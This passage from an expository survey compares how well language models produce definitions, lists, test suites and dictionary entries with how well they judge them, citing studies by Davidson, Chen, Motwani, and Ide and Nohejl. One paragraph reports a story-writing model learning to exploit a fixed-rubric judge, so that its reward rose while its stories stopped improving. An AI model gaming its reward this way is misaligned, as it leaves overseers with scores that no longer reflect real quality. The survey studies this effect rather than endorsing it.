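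| Gap | Example | Can researchers mark the answers objectively? | Can they trace the ability to particular training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | confirming that Paris is the capital of France is easier than naming the capital | yes | yes |
| Computational | checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving it | yes | with difficulty |
| Aesthetic | recognising that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant is easier than writing it | no | probably not |

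Tasks involving definitions can show any of these gaps. Recognising a textbook definition is a factual task, and checking a theorem about it is a computational one. Judging whether a new definition captures an informal idea is closest to an aesthetic task, because nobody can mark the answer objectively. However, a counterexample gives people something more definite to argue about than taste.

To study the factual gap, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, for example that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight models on sentences stating these facts and tested them throughout training. The models learned to confirm the facts before they could supply them as answers. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to supply the answers collapsed, while their ability to confirm them faded more slowly. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a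 similar pattern with real share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. They tended to do badly at both tasks for older or obscure events, could do both for well-documented ones, and could confirm but not supply the answers for events in between.

The researchers also changed some of the invented facts by rewriting every training sentence to give a new answer. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but they confirmed both the old answer and the new one. If the same happens with definitions, a model might accept both a refuted definition and its replacement. The problem may be milder for definitions, since papers that refute a definition usually name it, while the rewritten sentences never mentioned that the old fact was wrong.

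Motwani and colleagues, whose fiction tests are an example of the aesthetic gap, used the gap to train the small model Qwen3-4B to write better stories. A frozen copy of the model compared pairs of its stories, and the preferred stories earned a higher reward. The copy judged by one criterion at first, and the researchers added another every 100 training steps. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. So a model's judgement can be good enough to improve its own writing, at least for a small model writing short fiction.

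Training with a fixed rubric worked less well. The reward kept rising, but the stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps because the model had learned to exploit the judge. Leike's critics feared this effect from training on human approval. Carnap's four criteria for a good explication would also make a fixed rubric, and a system trained on them for long enough might learn to write definitions that only look exact, simple and fruitful.

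### Listing what falls under a rule

You can define something by listing everything that falls under it, as examiners do when they write down all the acceptable answers to a question. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared how well language models write such lists with how well they judge candidate items one at a time.

In the simplest of their tests, a model saw 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "has at least eight letters". It either listed all the words that satisfied the rule or answered yes or no for each word separately. A program determined the correct answers, so the scores did not depend on any person's or model's opinion. The F1 score is twice the number of correct words chosen, divided by the sum of the number chosen and the number that satisfied the rule. If five words satisfy the rule and the model lists four,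 three of them correctly, its score is 2 × 3 / (4 + 5), or 0.67. The models also wrote some of the rules as short computer programs, which the researchers ran on the words.

| Model | Listing the words | Judging each word | Writing the rule as a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.60 | above 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.48 | 0.76 | above 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.48 | 0.77 | not tested |
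| GPT-5.1 | 0.67 | 0.93 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.88 | 0.96 | not tested |

The models in the table answered without a thinking mode. With thinking mode on, GPT-5.1 scored 0.98 on both listing and judging, and Opus 4.8 scored 0.96 on listing and almost 1 on judging. So the gap nearly disappears when a model can go through the words one by one before it answers, or can write a rule for a computer to apply.

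In another test, a model received the meaning of a word and had to either list every English word with that meaning or judge whether a particular word had it. The largest Qwen model scored 0.19 for listing and 0.79 for judging. It listed only 58% of the synonyms in WordNet, the lexical database used as the answer key. WordNet leaves out some real synonyms, so the listing score is unfairly low, and Chen and colleagues don't rely on that score to compare the two tasks.

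In these tests, both tasks begin with an undisputed rule. Saying whether "letter" has a double letter means checking one word against a definition, and listing words with double letters means applying the same definition many times. The gap between the two tasks is real, but neither involves producing or evaluating a definition.

### Tests that define a correct program

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues is closer to the task of producing a definition, because the models had to turn an informal description into exact conditions. Programmers often describe in words what a program should do, then write a test suite, which runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A program is acceptable if it passes, so the suite works as a definition of a correct program. The models wrote suites for 164 standard programming problems, and the researchers ran the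 suites on 1,560 correct solutions and 904 faulty ones.

Qwen models scored 0.74 to 0.90 when judging solutions individually, but the test suites they wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct solutions. The suites caught almost all the faulty solutions, but mainly because they rejected nearly everything. In a closer study of 164 suites from one model, 115 ran properly but rejected the reference solution, usually because the model had worked out the wrong expected result. Other suites required behaviour that was not in the description. These suites were too narrow as definitions of a correct solution, like a privacy standard that forbids publishing a list of town councillors.

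Thinking helped less here than with the word lists. With thinking, Opus 4.8's suites improved from 0.65 to 0.86 as classifiers of programs, still below the 0.96 the model scored when it judged programs directly. GPT-5.1's suites did not improve.

The researchers removed most of the bad suites with a simple check, discarding every suite that rejected a solution they already knew to be correct. Among the Qwen models' suites, this cut the share of correct programs rejected from at least 58% to about 5% or less, although only 20% to 39% of the suites survived. The rejection rate among surviving suites rose when the researchers ran them on programs that unrelated models had written, from 1% to 6% for one model. Trying a definition on one clear case, as Church and Kleene tried theirs on one calculable function after another, is a similar check. It takes little effort and catches definitions that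 are badly wrong, but it needs a case whose answer is not in doubt.

### Finding planted mistakes

Chen and colleagues also tested whether models could find mistakes in finished lists of synonyms. They took 240 correct lists and made two faulty versions of each, one with two wrong words added and one with two correct words removed. A model then reviewed each list and proposed changes.

| Reviewer | Wrong additions found | Missing words found |
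|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 71% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 86% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 86% | 38% |

The largest model found more missing words partly by proposing many more additions, averaging five and a half even for lists that were already correct. GPT-5.1 also proposed unneeded additions in a version of the test that used the rules about letters and gave the reviewer all 15 candidate words. It named 64% of the missing words, but it also proposed additions to correct lists 54% of the time, and the difference was too small to rule out chance.

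A reviewer can question a wrong word because it is on the page, but has to think of a missing one. Most definitions are rules, and a rule doesn't name the things it covers. Sweeney's definition of k-anonymity covers Bob's table without mentioning it, so finding that counterexample is as hard as finding a missing word. If the result carries over, evaluating a rule is like looking for missing words, the harder of the two reviewing tasks, whether the rule is too broad or too narrow.

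### Scoring dictionary definitions

Lexicographers write and evaluate definitions of notions that ordinary speakers know well. In *Towards Automated Lexicography*, Ide, Nohejl and colleagues (2026) had language models write definitions for a Japanese learner's dictionary and had another model score them. For comparison, they compiled 546 reference definitions of 325 words, which one of the researchers wrote and a professional lexicographer reviewed and corrected.

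The judging model scored each word's definitions from 0 to 100 on four criteria:

- Precision: the share of the new definitions that give a meaning found in the reference.
- Recall: the share of the reference meanings that the new definitions cover.
- Sense specificity: whether the definitions describe different meanings and don't repeat one.
- Guideline compliance: whether they follow the dictionary's rules of style.

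To test the judge, the researchers had an older model, GPT-4o, define 100 of the words. Four native Japanese speakers with a background in language technology scored the definitions. The researchers excluded the scores of the rater who agreed least with the others. They also dropped four words because the scoring revealed faults in their reference definitions, which the lexicographer had already reviewed.

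They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two judges rank the words identically and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.674 means that the judges put about 84% of pairs of words in the same order.

| Criterion | GPT-5.5 and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.563 | 0.533 |
| Recall | 0.539 | 0.465 |
| Sense specificity | 0.468 | 0.532 |
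| Guideline compliance | 0.919 | 0.838 |
| Average of the four scores | 0.674 | 0.577 |

GPT-5.5 agreed with the human raters slightly more than they agreed with one another, except on whether the meanings were distinct. Agreement was by far the highest on style, which includes things like the correct use of brackets. The choice of judge also mattered, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached only 0.556 on the average score and 0.256 on recall.

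This is a reasonable check on a scoring method, but it covers only part of evaluating a definition. GPT-5.5 was given the reference definitions, so scoring precision and recall was mostly a matter of comparing two texts. The annotators were given them too, and none was a lexicographer. The check also used definitions from GPT-4o, while in the main experiment GPT-5.5 scored definitions from newer models, which may make subtler mistakes. In that experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6's definitions scored 92 for precision, against 72 for definitions in Wiktionary, which volunteers write. But one of Claude's definitions of the Japanese word for "big" was "not worrying about small things", which the word doesn't mean. Ide and colleagues recommend that people review the definitions.

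The best writer and the best judge were different models. Given five examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote definitions that averaged 93.5, while GPT-5.5's averaged 91.7, with GPT-5.5 judging both sets. Ide and colleagues suggest that the best writer and judge differed because the judge works from a rubric and reference definitions, while the writer has only guidelines and a few examples. The difference in scores is small, but it's a reason not to assume that the system that writes the best definitions also evaluates them best.

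### A comparison that seems to be missing

No experiment appears to have tested the same people, or the same models, on both producing and evaluating definitions of one notion when the researchers knew the defects in advance. Chen and colleagues came closest by planting mistakes in lists of words, but the models reviewing the lists already had the meaning that every word on a list was supposed to share. Drucker and Mahowald's models wrote and challenged definitions of the same concepts, but nobody knew beforehand which definitions were faulty or how.

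An easy first experiment would use capture the flag. Siu and colleagues asked people to judge specifications, and another group could write some for the same game in the same amount of time. Researchers can already determine whether a specification guarantees a win, so they could compare the share of written specifications that are valid with the share of judgments that are correct. They would have to stop writers from submitting easy specifications, such as a rule so strict that it allows only one route to the flag. Otherwise the comparison would be as unfair as asking one person to write any program that halts and another to decide whether an arbitrary program does.

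Privacy and knowledge are harder to use, because the known defects in their definitions have been published, and language models have probably read about them. Researchers could instead invent a notion, as Davidson and colleagues invented facts, teach it to people through examples, and deliberately put faults in definitions of it. But to know which definitions were faulty, the researchers would need an exact account of the notion. People judging k-anonymity or von Mises's collectives had no exact account of privacy or randomness.
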